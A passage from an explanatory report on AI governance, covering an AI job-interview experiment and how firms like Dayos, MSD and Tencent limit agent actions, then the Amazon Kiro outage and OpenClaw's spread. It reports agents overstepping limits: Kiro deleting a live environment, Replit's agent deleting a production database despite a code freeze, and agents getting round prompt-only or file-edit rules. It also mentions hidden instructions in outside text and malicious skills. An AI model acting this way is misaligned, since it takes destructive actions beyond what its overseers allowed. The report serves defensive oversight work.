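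Applicants who picked the AI scored lower on the language test (3.14 out of 6) than those who picked a human (3.37). Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, if employers treat the choice as evidence of ability, weaker applicants end up worse off than if employers had assigned interviewers at random. A firm that offers the choice as a courtesy could prevent this by not telling recruiters what the applicant chose. At PSG, recruiters knew the choice when the applicant had come to the office in person.

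### How an interviewer shapes a decision it doesn't take

The same recruiters made the decisions in both groups, under the same instructions. Those who made many offers after human interviews also tended to make many after AI interviews, so they seem to have kept their own standards. Yet 69% of the recruiters made offers at a higher rate when the AI had done the interview. Much of this difference probably came from the information they got from the interviews.

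Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to sort the interview transcripts and found that human recruiters had ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. The AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. The AI also covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters.

Suppose an applicant lives 30 kilometres from the office. A recruiter hears this and ends the call after three minutes. If the AI interviews her instead, it continues the call and records that she has two years of call-centre experience and is about to move closer. A recruiter who later applied the same standard to both records would probably reject her based on the first but might hire her based on the second.

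The AI also changed how applicants talked. They had more back-and-forth with it than with a human, asked fewer questions of their own and used fewer filler acknowledgements like "uh-huh". In the human interviews, applicants who talked this way were more likely to get an offer. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian concludes that "AI changes how information is expressed in the interview" and that this information predicts whether the person suits the job. The retention figures are consistent with that, but some of the effect could come from presentation. An applicant who asks three sensible questions about night shifts may look less promising on a transcript than an equally able applicant who asks none.

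An AI interviewer could also harm an applicant's chances. If its speech recognition turns "I can work nights" into "I can't work nights", the recruiter will discover the error only by listening to the recording. If the AI never asks about a three-year gap in someone's career, even the recording won't explain it. Bank of Singapore's managers face a similar difficulty when an AI-drafted memo leaves out a document.

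Jabarian and Henkel see the AI's consistency as one of its main advantages. Recruiters interview in different ways, so some of the differences between applicants' records come from the interviewer, and a consistent AI reduces this noise. I think this is right, but consistency also spreads mistakes. If one recruiter asks a misleading question, it affects that recruiter's applicants, but if the AI had asked it in this experiment, it could have affected up to 40,000 people.

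Recruiters in the human group judged their own interviews, but those in the AI group judged interviews conducted by the AI. The experiment had no group in which one person did the interview and another made the decision. Some of the improvement may therefore come from separating the two jobs, which a firm could do without AI.

### How recruiters weighed the AI's evidence

Recruiters gave the AI interviews slightly higher scores than their own, 2.01 against 1.90 on average, but relied on those scores less. The analysis covers applicants who came to PSG's offices, and it compares applicants whose scores differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary:

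| Increase in the chance of an offer for a score one standard deviation higher | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interview score | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Language test | 11.5 points | 13.7 points |

The finding that recruiters gave more weight to the language test is less certain than the finding that they gave less weight to the interview, but they seem to have shifted towards the evidence that the AI interviewer hadn't collected. This is roughly the opposite of automation bias, and it was possible only because PSG had a separate test. If a company let one AI system conduct the interview, mark the test and summarise both, recruiters would have no independent evidence to rely on.

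Recruiters' review of the AI interviews also took time. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI interviews took place sooner, but the longer wait for recruiters' decisions meant that the whole process took a median of 22 days, compared with 19 for human interviews.

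The financial savings are uncertain too. Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. A manager who wants the AI to save more time or money will be tempted to shorten the human review, or eventually drop it. Little evidence supports dropping it. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that AI could safely make final hiring decisions on its own.

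### The applicants nobody hired

About 90% of applicants in each group received no offer. Some had dropped out or were clearly unsuitable, but others may have been good candidates whom the recruiter misjudged, for example because the AI garbled their answers. Researchers can't tell which of these applicants could have done the job, because only people who were hired have a work record.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for such a mistake. A PSG recruiter made the decision, a client company was filling the job, and an outside supplier provided the AI voice technology. The recruiter could truthfully say that the transcript supported a rejection, and the supplier could say that it never rejected anyone. The experiment measured hiring outcomes and applicants' satisfaction, so its results do not establish who owes the applicant an explanation.

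For remote applications, PSG used an algorithm to score how much detail each person had given in the online form, and it screened out those below a certain score. The decision to reject these applicants came from a simple filter, before the AI interviewer or a recruiter was involved.

We also don't know whether the recruiters' checking got worse over time. A core group of 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications, about 1,400 each in three months. The results cover their decisions, but not how much of each recording they played or whether they played less by June. The support staff's growing use of suggestions is a reason to look into this, which PSG could do by logging how long recruiters spend on each recording.

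To estimate wrongful rejections, a firm could have a second recruiter interview a random sample of rejected applicants, mixed with some people who received offers so that the recruiter can't guess the first decision. At the researchers' estimate of $2.48 per interview, 200 interviews with rejected applicants would cost about $500. If ten of the 200 seemed to deserve an offer, that would suggest that about 500 of every 10,000 rejections were mistaken, with a plausible range of roughly 270 to 900. The second recruiter could also be wrong, so the firm would learn more by hiring some of these people and seeing how they do.

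### X0PA's safeguards

X0PA, a recruitment software company in Singapore, sells AI agents that help employers assess, rank and interview candidates. IMDA's case study describes human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. The shortlisting checkpoint lets a recruiter step in before only a few candidates remain. But if, for example, 500 people apply and the recruiter sees only the 20 that the system ranks highest, approving that list means rejecting 480 people without looking at them. The checkpoint would be more useful if the recruiter also saw a random sample of the lower-ranked applicants.

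X0PA shows recruiters its matching scores and the reasons for its rankings. If a candidate scores low for lack of management experience, the recruiter can check the CV. Showing reasons helps less with something the AI never asked about. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. A convincing reason can make a wrong score harder to reject, much as convincing sources led some doctors to abandon correct answers.

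X0PA also trains recruiters on specific ways its agents can fail. The agents may misread an unusual career path or assess someone with little recorded history less reliably, and interview agents may miss aspects of communication style or specialist knowledge. This training is probably more useful than a general course on AI, because recruiters learn which candidates need a closer look. For example, a recruiter who sees a low score for a nurse turned software tester knows to read the whole CV. The training can't prepare recruiters for failures that X0PA hasn't discovered yet.

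Recruiters can override the agents' recommendations and give feedback, which X0PA can use to refine the system. The value of this feedback depends on the recruiters' judgment. If they repeatedly override the system because they distrust career breaks, it may learn to penalize candidates who have taken them.

IMDA's case study gives no override rates, error rates or hiring results. X0PA or one of its customers could test the scores and reasons by randomly hiding them from some recruiters, then comparing whom the two groups shortlist and how their hires perform.

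## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone: Dayos, MSD and Tencent

PSG's AI interviewer gathered information, and a recruiter made every job offer. An agent that resets a password or edits a file has already acted by the time anyone looks at the result. A company using such agents therefore has to decide beforehand which actions they may take alone and which need a human checkpoint. It may also want to prohibit some actions entirely.

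### Ten risk factors

The scope of an agent's actions and its autonomy are two of ten risk factors that IMDA lists. Five affect how much harm an error would do, and five affect how likely an error is:

| | Factor | Riskier | Less risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Domain | Makes financial transactions | Summarises internal meetings |
| | Sensitive data | Reads customers' personal records | Uses public information |
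| | External systems | Sends data to another firm's software | Works only with internal tools |
| | Scope of actions | Can change a database | Can only read it |
| | Reversibility | Emails people outside the company | Schedules meetings |
| **Likelihood** | Autonomy | Chooses every step itself | Follows a written procedure |
| | Task complexity | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy | Lists the action points from a meeting |
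| | Outside exposure | Browses the open web | Searches an internal knowledge base |
| | Outside supply | Comes from a vendor that reveals little about how it works | Comes from an in-house team |
| | System complexity | Shares decisions with other agents | Works alone through a fixed sequence |

External connections belong to both groups. An agent linked to another firm's software can leak data to it, which makes an error worse. Text from outside can also contain hidden instructions that misdirect the agent, which makes an error more likely.

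IMDA does not weight the factors, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. It prefers to limit agents through access controls that make an action impossible, rather than through instructions not to take it. It also points out that software with fixed rules suits some tasks better than an agent does.

### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, built a ticketing agent on Hero, the platform it sells, to replace its ServiceNow help-desk software. According to IMDA's case study, the replacement took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence costs. Help-desk requests vary widely in risk, and a single rating for the whole agent would be too strict for some and too loose for others, so Dayos rated each type of request separately.

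Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three groups:

| Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
|---:|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | The agent acts, with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. |
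| 30% | Updates to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping, failed connections between systems | The agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix. An engineer must approve it. |
| 10% | Releasing software into live use, security changes, permission changes | People do the work without the agent. |

When the agent works without an engineer, it proposes a solution, and the employee who sent the ticket confirms it or pushes back until the problem is solved. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action so that the auditor can examine them. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the actions it withholds from the agent once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work in practice.

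Dayos's own figures for how much the agent does alone don't quite match. A Dayos release on CIO Dive (2026) repeats the 60/30/10 split, but a later one, Alvinology's *Dayos Releases Athena* (2026), reports that the agent autonomously resolves 60% of the lowest-risk tickets. If the lowest-risk tickets make up 60% of all tickets, the agent closes only 36% of the total alone. Dayos has an interest in showing that its product works, and neither release gives an error rate or audit results.

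### Placing a new type of ticket

Suppose managers start asking the agent to delete the accounts of people who have left the company. Deleting the wrong account would be a fairly serious mistake, because it would lock out a colleague and could destroy years of email. Many systems keep deleted accounts for a few weeks, so the deletion can be undone during that time. Review is easy, because only a handful of these tickets arrive each week and an engineer can check each name against the staff records in two minutes. It therefore seems right to require an engineer's approval before the agent deletes an account.

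The company could also split the ticket in two. The agent would suspend the account immediately, and an engineer would approve the deletion a month later. An engineer can undo a suspension in minutes, so this reduces the harm of a mistake without slowing down the urgent part. But a suspension might count as a permission change on Dayos's list, in which case the agent would not be allowed to make it.

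The question about human review is the hardest to apply, because a "no" can count for or against automating an action. Nobody can realistically review thousands of password resets, but each does little harm, so that is a reason to automate them. If nobody can realistically review a change to the company's firewall, that is a reason to withhold it from the agent. A company that only added up three scores would miss this difference. IMDA's case study doesn't explain how Dayos combined its scores.

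### MSD reviews agents before launch

MSD, the pharmaceutical company known as Merck in the United States, classifies agents instead of individual actions. It assigns each agent to one of five levels of agency, based on what the agent may do, what data it can access and how closely people oversee it. The company has 75,000 employees and uses agents for work such as preparing clinical trial protocols and reviewing documents for quality.

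An agent's level of autonomy determines who must approve it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. The specialists responsible for the company's overall IT design also review agents at the higher levels, with testing where appropriate. At the very top, MSD wants more than monitoring, so it is building a runtime check that automatically tests each proposed action just before the agent carries it out. It will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until this check is in place.

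MSD also confines agents built into vendors' software to that software by default. This would help with the gradual drift from advice to action that Menon describes. If an update adds an agent to a scheduling tool, the agent can rearrange the calendar but cannot access the personnel system.

Reviewing agents in advance takes far less staff time than approving their actions, but the approval relies on how the agent was described on the day of the review. A new tool or a different language model can make a low-level agent riskier. IMDA proposes defining in advance which changes trigger a new review. Rewording a prompt might need only a light check, whereas a model update or a change in autonomy might need a full one. The case study doesn't include the number of agents MSD has rejected or moved to a higher level, so it is unclear how strict the reviews are.

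### Approval settings in Tencent's CodeBuddy

The Chinese technology company Tencent faces a finer-grained version of the problem with CodeBuddy, an agent its engineers use to write, test and release software. One task may involve hundreds of small actions, so CodeBuddy's default settings depend on the kind of action:

| Action | Default approval |
|---|---|
| Read a file | None |
| Edit a file | Required, and valid until the session ends |
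| Run a command | Required, and can become permanent for that command or project |
| Reach the network | Required |

An agent can expose secrets by reading a file, even though reading doesn't change the file. The *Security* page of CodeBuddy's documentation therefore recommends blocking the agent from files that contain passwords or keys.

Users and companies can adjust the defaults with rules that allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask each time. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, a prohibition always overrides a permission, and when a user picks "don't ask again", CodeBuddy saves a lasting rule based on the beginning of the command. Such a rule can allow more than the user intended. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "git", a tool for managing versions of code, lets the agent check a project's state but also send changes to a shared server.

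IMDA reports that CodeBuddy guards against this by asking again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has allowed it before. In IMDA's example, an approved command for fetching a web page later appears with a second command attached, which writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy checks each part of a combined command separately, so it should detect the addition. But in CodeBuddy's stated order of checks, a permission from a trusted source takes effect before the safety check and can bypass it. A single risky command that matches such a permission might therefore run without CodeBuddy asking the user. A company should test this before relying on the safeguard.

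An agent can also get around a prohibition. A rule against editing a file doesn't stop it from running a small program that edits the file. To prevent this, CodeBuddy points users to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the operating system limits what commands can access.

### What approvals cost in staff time

Suppose a company receives 1,000 IT tickets a day and, as at Dayos, an engineer has to approve 30% of them. If a proper check takes five minutes, the 300 approvals take 25 staff hours a day. Five engineers can manage this if each spends five hours a day on approvals.

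Then the volume grows tenfold, perhaps because other software starts filing tickets automatically. The 3,000 approvals now require 250 hours a day, but the company still has 25. Without more staff, something else has to change:

| What the company does with its 25 hours | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeps each check at five minutes | The queue grows by 2,700 tickets a day and reaches 13,500 after five days |
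| Approves or rejects every ticket the same day | Each check takes 30 seconds |
| Sends engineers only what they can check properly | The share of tickets needing approval falls from 30% to 3% |

Thirty-second checks are more dangerous than a growing queue because they are harder to notice. Tickets still close on time, each with an engineer's approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. Tracking review times, as IMDA advises, would make a drop from five minutes to 30 seconds easy to see, but the override rate would be harder to interpret.

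Reducing the share to 3% works only if the company can tell which 3% of tickets matter most. If it can't, it is just relabelling 2,700 risky tickets a day as safe.

### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumes that an engineer checks the last ticket of the day as carefully as the first. But people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and others call approval fatigue. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A company might take a long run of approvals as proof that it can safely automate an action, when the reviewers were too tired to check carefully.

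Fatigue also means that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Suppose engineers review 300 tickets containing 10 harmful proposals, while another 600 tickets containing 2 are automated. If the engineers catch 80% of the harmful proposals they review, they stop 8, and the other 4 of the 12 are carried out. If they have to review all 900 tickets and the extra work lowers their catch rate to 50%, they stop only 6, and 6 are carried out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the safest policy sends people only some of the agent's actions. Because it is a modelling study, a company cannot learn from it how quickly its own engineers tire.

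Users may also turn the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. CodeBuddy offers one mode that accepts all file edits and another that skips permission checks. The second mode still asks about a few catastrophic commands, such as deleting everything in the user's home folder, and a company can disable that mode.

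IMDA's main recommendation is to require approval only for significant steps, such as irreversible actions or unusual behaviour, and to keep each request short and clear about the risk. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* gives the example of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without external tools. GovTech later let users run agents in sandboxes, where some commands need no approval because they can do little damage. This reduces the number of approval requests without asking people to be less careful.

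IMDA also suggests letting users set some approval boundaries themselves, as Tencent does for each project. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found that participants who received ordinary prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. In the initial sample, participants who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those with ordinary prompts (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit. It seems safer for a company to set the minimum restrictions itself and let users only add to them.

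### Tickets in the wrong group

Dayos's people decided which types of ticket are safe to automate, but the agent reads each incoming ticket and works out how to handle it. If it gets this wrong, a ticket that should have gone to a person may never reach one. Access requests are in the automated group and permission changes are in the withheld group, yet giving somebody access to a folder usually means changing a permission, so a ticket that says "I can't open the payroll folder" could belong to either group.

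IMDA recommends testing before launch whether an agent sends cases to a human when it should. The audits every two weeks can catch mistakes that testing missed, since the agent's records include its reasons for classifying each ticket. But a random audit can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tickets a day and wrongly treats one permission change a day as a routine access request. After ten working days, there are 10 of these errors among about 6,000 automated tickets. An auditor who examines 200 at random has a 29% chance of seeing any of them. If 500 of the 6,000 tickets involved a change to someone's access and the auditor picks 200 of those at random, the chance is over 99%.

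Access controls give stronger protection because they don't depend on the classification. Dayos says its controls block unauthorised tool calls whatever the agent's reasoning. For access requests, this means the agent can give people access only to folders on a list of harmless ones. Somebody has to maintain that list. IMDA's case study mentions a reviewer for the audits and engineers for the approvals, but doesn't say who at Dayos is accountable for the classification.

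### Small errors that add up

IMDA's case study is too optimistic in claiming that errors in Dayos's automated group cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again but cannot take back any files the impostor copied in the meantime.

Even harmless errors add up, like the online shop's small refunds. If the agent gets 1% of its 600 automated tickets a day wrong, 60 errors accumulate between audits. At 20 minutes of staff time each, fixing them takes 20 hours. With ten times as many tickets, it takes 200 hours. Auditing scales better than approvals, because 200 randomly chosen tickets give about as good an estimate of the error rate among 60,000 as among 6,000, but the audit can still come up to two weeks after an error.

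IMDA suggests limits on how often an agent can use a tool and alerts for unusual patterns, both of which work faster than an audit. For example, if the help desk normally resets 20 passwords an hour, the company could pause the agent at 60 and have an engineer investigate. The framework doesn't specify how to set such a threshold, or how much cumulative harm should move a type of ticket into a stricter group.

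### What an employee's confirmation is worth

In most of Dayos's tickets, only the employee who asked for help confirms the agent's solution at the time. If she asked for access to a folder, she can tell whether it now opens, but she probably can't tell whether the agent gave her access by adding her to a group that can also see everyone's salary. She also has little reason to check once her problem is gone.

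Sometimes even an expert can't tell from a request alone whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Suppose a purchasing employee who can already add new suppliers to the system asks for permission to approve invoices. Each permission is normal for someone in the department, but together they would let one person invent a supplier and approve its bills. A reviewer needs to see the employee's existing permissions to spot this.

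IMDA advises companies to ensure that reviewers have the expertise to evaluate the agent's actions. Dayos does this for the tickets that need an engineer, but not for the automated ones. CodeBuddy makes its users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. That is reasonable for Tencent's engineers, but less so for a marketing analyst who uses the same kind of tool to build a web page. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, for instance by telling the user that a command will make a compressed copy of a database and leave the original unchanged. An analyst can understand that, but may not know that the database contains customer records that the company forbids copying.

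## Agents with too much access: Amazon's Kiro in China and OpenClaw

Dayos and Tencent chose in advance what their agents may do. But an agent often works under an employee's account, and if that account can do more than the company realises, so can the agent. Amazon blamed excessive permissions for an outage in China in December 2025 that involved its coding agent, Kiro. A few months later, people across China were installing OpenClaw, an agent that by default can open any file its user can.

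### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times made the outage public in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI agent, make changes to the system. Kiro had decided that the best solution was to delete the environment (the set-up in which the service runs) and build it again.

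Amazon published a reply the next day that disputed the story. The two accounts still agree on several points:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A system that lets customers explore their costs | Cost Explorer and nothing else |
| Place | Parts of mainland China | One of its 39 regions worldwide |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | The use of AI was a coincidence; no comment on the deletion |
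| Permissions | Kiro had the same ones as its operator | The engineer had more than expected, because of a misconfigured role |
| Second person's approval | Not required, though it normally would be | Peer review is now mandatory |

The affected service, its location and the excessive permissions are therefore well established. The 13-hour duration and the deletion were reported by unnamed sources, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

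Accounts conflict over whether there was a second outage. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, had contributed to an earlier one. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements could both be true if the earlier problem was outside AWS, but the company didn't explain.

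The December outage did little harm. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption, and most companies can go a day without seeing their cloud bill. An agent with similar permissions over a payment system could do far more damage.

### Whose error was it?

Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use in cloud computing). It argues that any developer tool, or an engineer typing commands, could have caused the same problem. This is partly right, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the role had not allowed it.

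But having too many permissions is not the engineer's mistake unless the engineer set up the role. Amazon has not said who configured it, who should have noticed that it allowed more than the company expected, or whether the engineer knew how much it allowed. The phrase "user error" suggests that the engineer was at fault, but Amazon's own explanation points at least as much to whoever manages access.

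Amazon also called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The role did let Kiro do too much, but Kiro's autonomy determined whether anyone would see its plan before it acted. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so presumably the engineer either approved the deletion or had let Kiro work without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, but a human checkpoint might have too, so it seems wrong to rule out autonomy as a cause.

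Agents may also make existing mistakes in permissions more dangerous. An engineer might for years have an unnecessary permission to delete a live system and never think of using it, but an agent looking for any way to fix a fault may well try it. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures. It had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so agents were receiving the permissions of more and more engineers.

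Amazon built Kiro, used it and ran the service that failed, so it was accountable whichever part of the company made the mistake. But Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies. If a customer's agent deletes something under a badly configured role, Amazon could again call it user error, and the user would be the customer. Companies that buy such tools should take Amazon's explanation as a warning that the supplier expects them to set the permissions correctly.

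After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all. Amazon did not say whether it had reduced the permissions that agents inherit from engineers. Peer review may not be enough, because a colleague could agree that an engineer needs access to Cost Explorer without knowing that Kiro is about to delete it.

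In March 2026, Amazon gave a similar explanation for separate outages in its online shop. It said only one of the incidents involved AI, and AI was not the cause. According to Fortune (2026), it added that its own systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have. This explanation is more useful than the one for December because Amazon accepts that a company's systems should limit the damage from a mistake.

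### Instructions and enforced limits

The Financial Times doesn't report that anyone had told Kiro not to delete the environment. In an earlier incident outside the region, in July 2025, a coding agent made by the American software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite a clear instruction. As Menon recounts, the customer's founder had told it not to touch production during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The instruction didn't remove the agent's ability to delete the database.

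An agent's language model receives an instruction as text, together with the task, file contents, error messages and a record of the work so far, and produces the next action from all of this. The instruction therefore makes a forbidden action less likely, but not impossible. The model may misjudge what the instruction covers, for example by mistaking a live database for a test copy. In a long task, the instruction may also lose influence as other text accumulates. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in their prompts.

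An enforced limit works outside the model. When the agent tries to delete a database, it has to present a credential. The database refuses the request if that credential doesn't permit deletion, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

Many instructions have an enforceable equivalent:

| Telling the agent | Limiting what it can do |
|---|---|
| "Do not change the live database" | Its credential only lets it read the database |
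| "Ask before you delete anything" | The storage system holds every deletion until a person approves it |
| "Do not email customers" | It has no access to an email account |
| "Stop when we tell you to" | A person can cancel its credentials and shut down its computer |

The difference matters even for an agent that nearly always obeys. Suppose a company's agents face 10,000 situations a year in which a forbidden action would help them finish a task, and they follow the instruction 99.9% of the time. They would break it about ten times a year. The company could tolerate ten emails in the wrong tone, but not ten deleted customer databases.

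Enforced limits can also be wrong, as Amazon's misconfigured role shows. IMDA advises companies to test them by asking an agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do and checking that it fails. A company should do this on a copy of its systems, in case the agent succeeds.

Some rules are also hard to express as permissions. An email system can block every message or hold each one for approval, but no simple permission distinguishes a misleading message from an honest one. IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the best safeguard where a fixed rule can't define the risk. That model can also make mistakes, so the company should use it only where a simple permission won't work.

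Amazon itself sells tools that enforce limits on what agents can do. In the month of the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced controls that run outside the agent's code and block unauthorised actions. A year later, AWS previewed Greenlight, which turns rules written in ordinary language into fixed checks. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that a rule can still be wrong even if it is enforced every time.

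### How OpenClaw spread in China

Amazon knew that its engineers were using Kiro, but a company may not know that its employees are using OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that they can install without asking anyone. OpenClaw started as a hobby project and came out in November 2025. Users give it tasks through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can draft emails, manage calendars, read files and run programs. It remembers earlier conversations, and users can extend it with "skills" that other people have published.

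In early 2026, OpenClaw became a craze in China, where people called setting up an agent "raising a lobster", after OpenClaw's logo. According to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), many lost interest within a month because a local agent took too much time, skill and money to set up. In March, Tencent made setup easier by launching versions for WeChat and desktop computers, and a one-click installation for mobile devices. This also meant that more people could install an agent without understanding what it could access.

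Chinese authorities sent notices warning government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices, Bloomberg reported on 11 March. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The ban also covered personal phones on the company's network for some employees, including at state-run banks, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

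These details come from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify them. But heise online's *AI bot hype in China* reports that CNCERT, China's national cybersecurity centre, also publicly warned about uncritical use of OpenClaw. Later in March, China released security guidance for OpenClaw's users, developers and cloud providers, so it doesn't seem to have wanted a nationwide ban.

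Staff can ignore or misunderstand a notice, just as an agent can ignore or misunderstand an instruction. A bank can enforce the ban by letting its computers run only approved software and keeping unknown devices off its network. Even then, an employee could forward work files to a personal laptop and run OpenClaw on them at home. To prevent that, the bank would have to restrict where its files can go.

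### Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw

Singapore published advice on using OpenClaw more safely. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) came out on 14 May, and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) followed two weeks later with a shorter *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

OpenClaw's main problem is similar to Kiro's. Unless the user turns on a sandbox, OpenClaw has the same privileges as the account that installed it. In a shared chat channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present. It may also send files and emails to the outside company that runs its language model, without the user realising.

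By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, over ten of them critical. Researchers had found 824 malicious skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace by 16 February, up from 341 at the start of the month. The developers have fixed many of the vulnerabilities, but IMDA says new ones still appear frequently.

IMDA advises companies to keep the open-source version of OpenClaw away from critical systems and sensitive data. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything, giving each agent its own accounts and credentials, and logging every action in a way that shows which agent took it. By default, OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so evidence of an incident could disappear before anyone looks for it.

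Suppose a sales manager wants OpenClaw to arrange meetings with clients. If she installs it on her work laptop, it can read her contracts and may find her saved passwords. Under the guidance, it would run on a separate device, with an account that can see her calendar but not her files. It could draft invitations, but a person would have to approve each one before it went to a client. IMDA wants companies to have their systems enforce such approvals where possible.

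This is good advice, but it asks a lot of a small company. OpenClaw has no built-in way to give different users different permissions, so the company has to add those controls itself. IMDA acknowledges that standards for fine-grained limits on agents are still in development. A bank with a security team may manage this, but a firm of 20 people probably can't. It would do better to keep OpenClaw away from business data. The guidance draws on the experience of organisations such as GovTech, Grab and Tencent, but it includes no measurements of how much the precautions reduce incidents.

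The restrictions also make OpenClaw less useful, since a personal assistant can't do much with email it can't see. IMDA wants companies to accept the risks of broader access deliberately, instead of through default settings that nobody reviewed.

### A register of agents

A company can't limit an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs a register that lists each agent's purpose, owner and permissions, and who can shut it down. If the register relies on staff to add their agents, it will soon be out of date. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system, which also tracks each agent's permissions. If the company's systems accept only these identities, an unregistered agent can't log in under its own identity, although it could still use an employee's login.

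A register would have helped most with OpenClaw, because it would have shown a company which installations it had approved and which it still had to find. The Chinese order to report existing installations would produce a rough first version of that register. But employees who expect to lose a useful tool have a reason not to report it, so a company also needs to search its network. KBY Technologies reports that AWS has announced a service for finding agents.

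Just listing Kiro in a register would have achieved little, because Amazon already knew about it. The outage might not have happened if Amazon had regularly checked the permissions listed there against those the role actually gave. In the Replit case, a register would probably have changed nothing, because the founder was instructing the agent himself.

### A separate identity and a named owner

When an agent uses an employee's account, the logs attribute its actions to the employee, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether an engineer or an agent deleted a system. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The company should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for somebody else. With these records, Amazon could have seen at once that Kiro made the change and for whom.

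On 1 December 2026, AWS announced that its customers' agents would be able to have their own verifiable identities instead of borrowing an employee's permissions, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. With a separate identity, a company can give the agent fewer permissions than the employee has, and cancel them without locking the employee out.

AWS's principle is to give an agent "no more access than the person it's working for", and IMDA has a similar rule. That limit would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, because the engineer already had too much access. Kiro could have had its own identity, stayed within the engineer's permissions and still deleted the environment.

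Amazon left open who should have known what the role allowed, and a named owner for each agent would help answer that. The owner would have to justify each permission and review them all when the agent's task changes. For OpenClaw, the owner could be the sales manager who uses it, with the IT department responsible for the technical limits. If the manager leaves, the company should transfer the agent to a new owner or shut it down.

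Identity systems don't yet handle some kinds of agents well. IMDA points to agents that work for several people with different permissions, and to agents that create other agents. If an agent serves both a finance director, who may see salaries, and a trainee, who may not, the company has to ensure that the agent doesn't use the director's permissions to answer the trainee's questions.

### The least access the task needs

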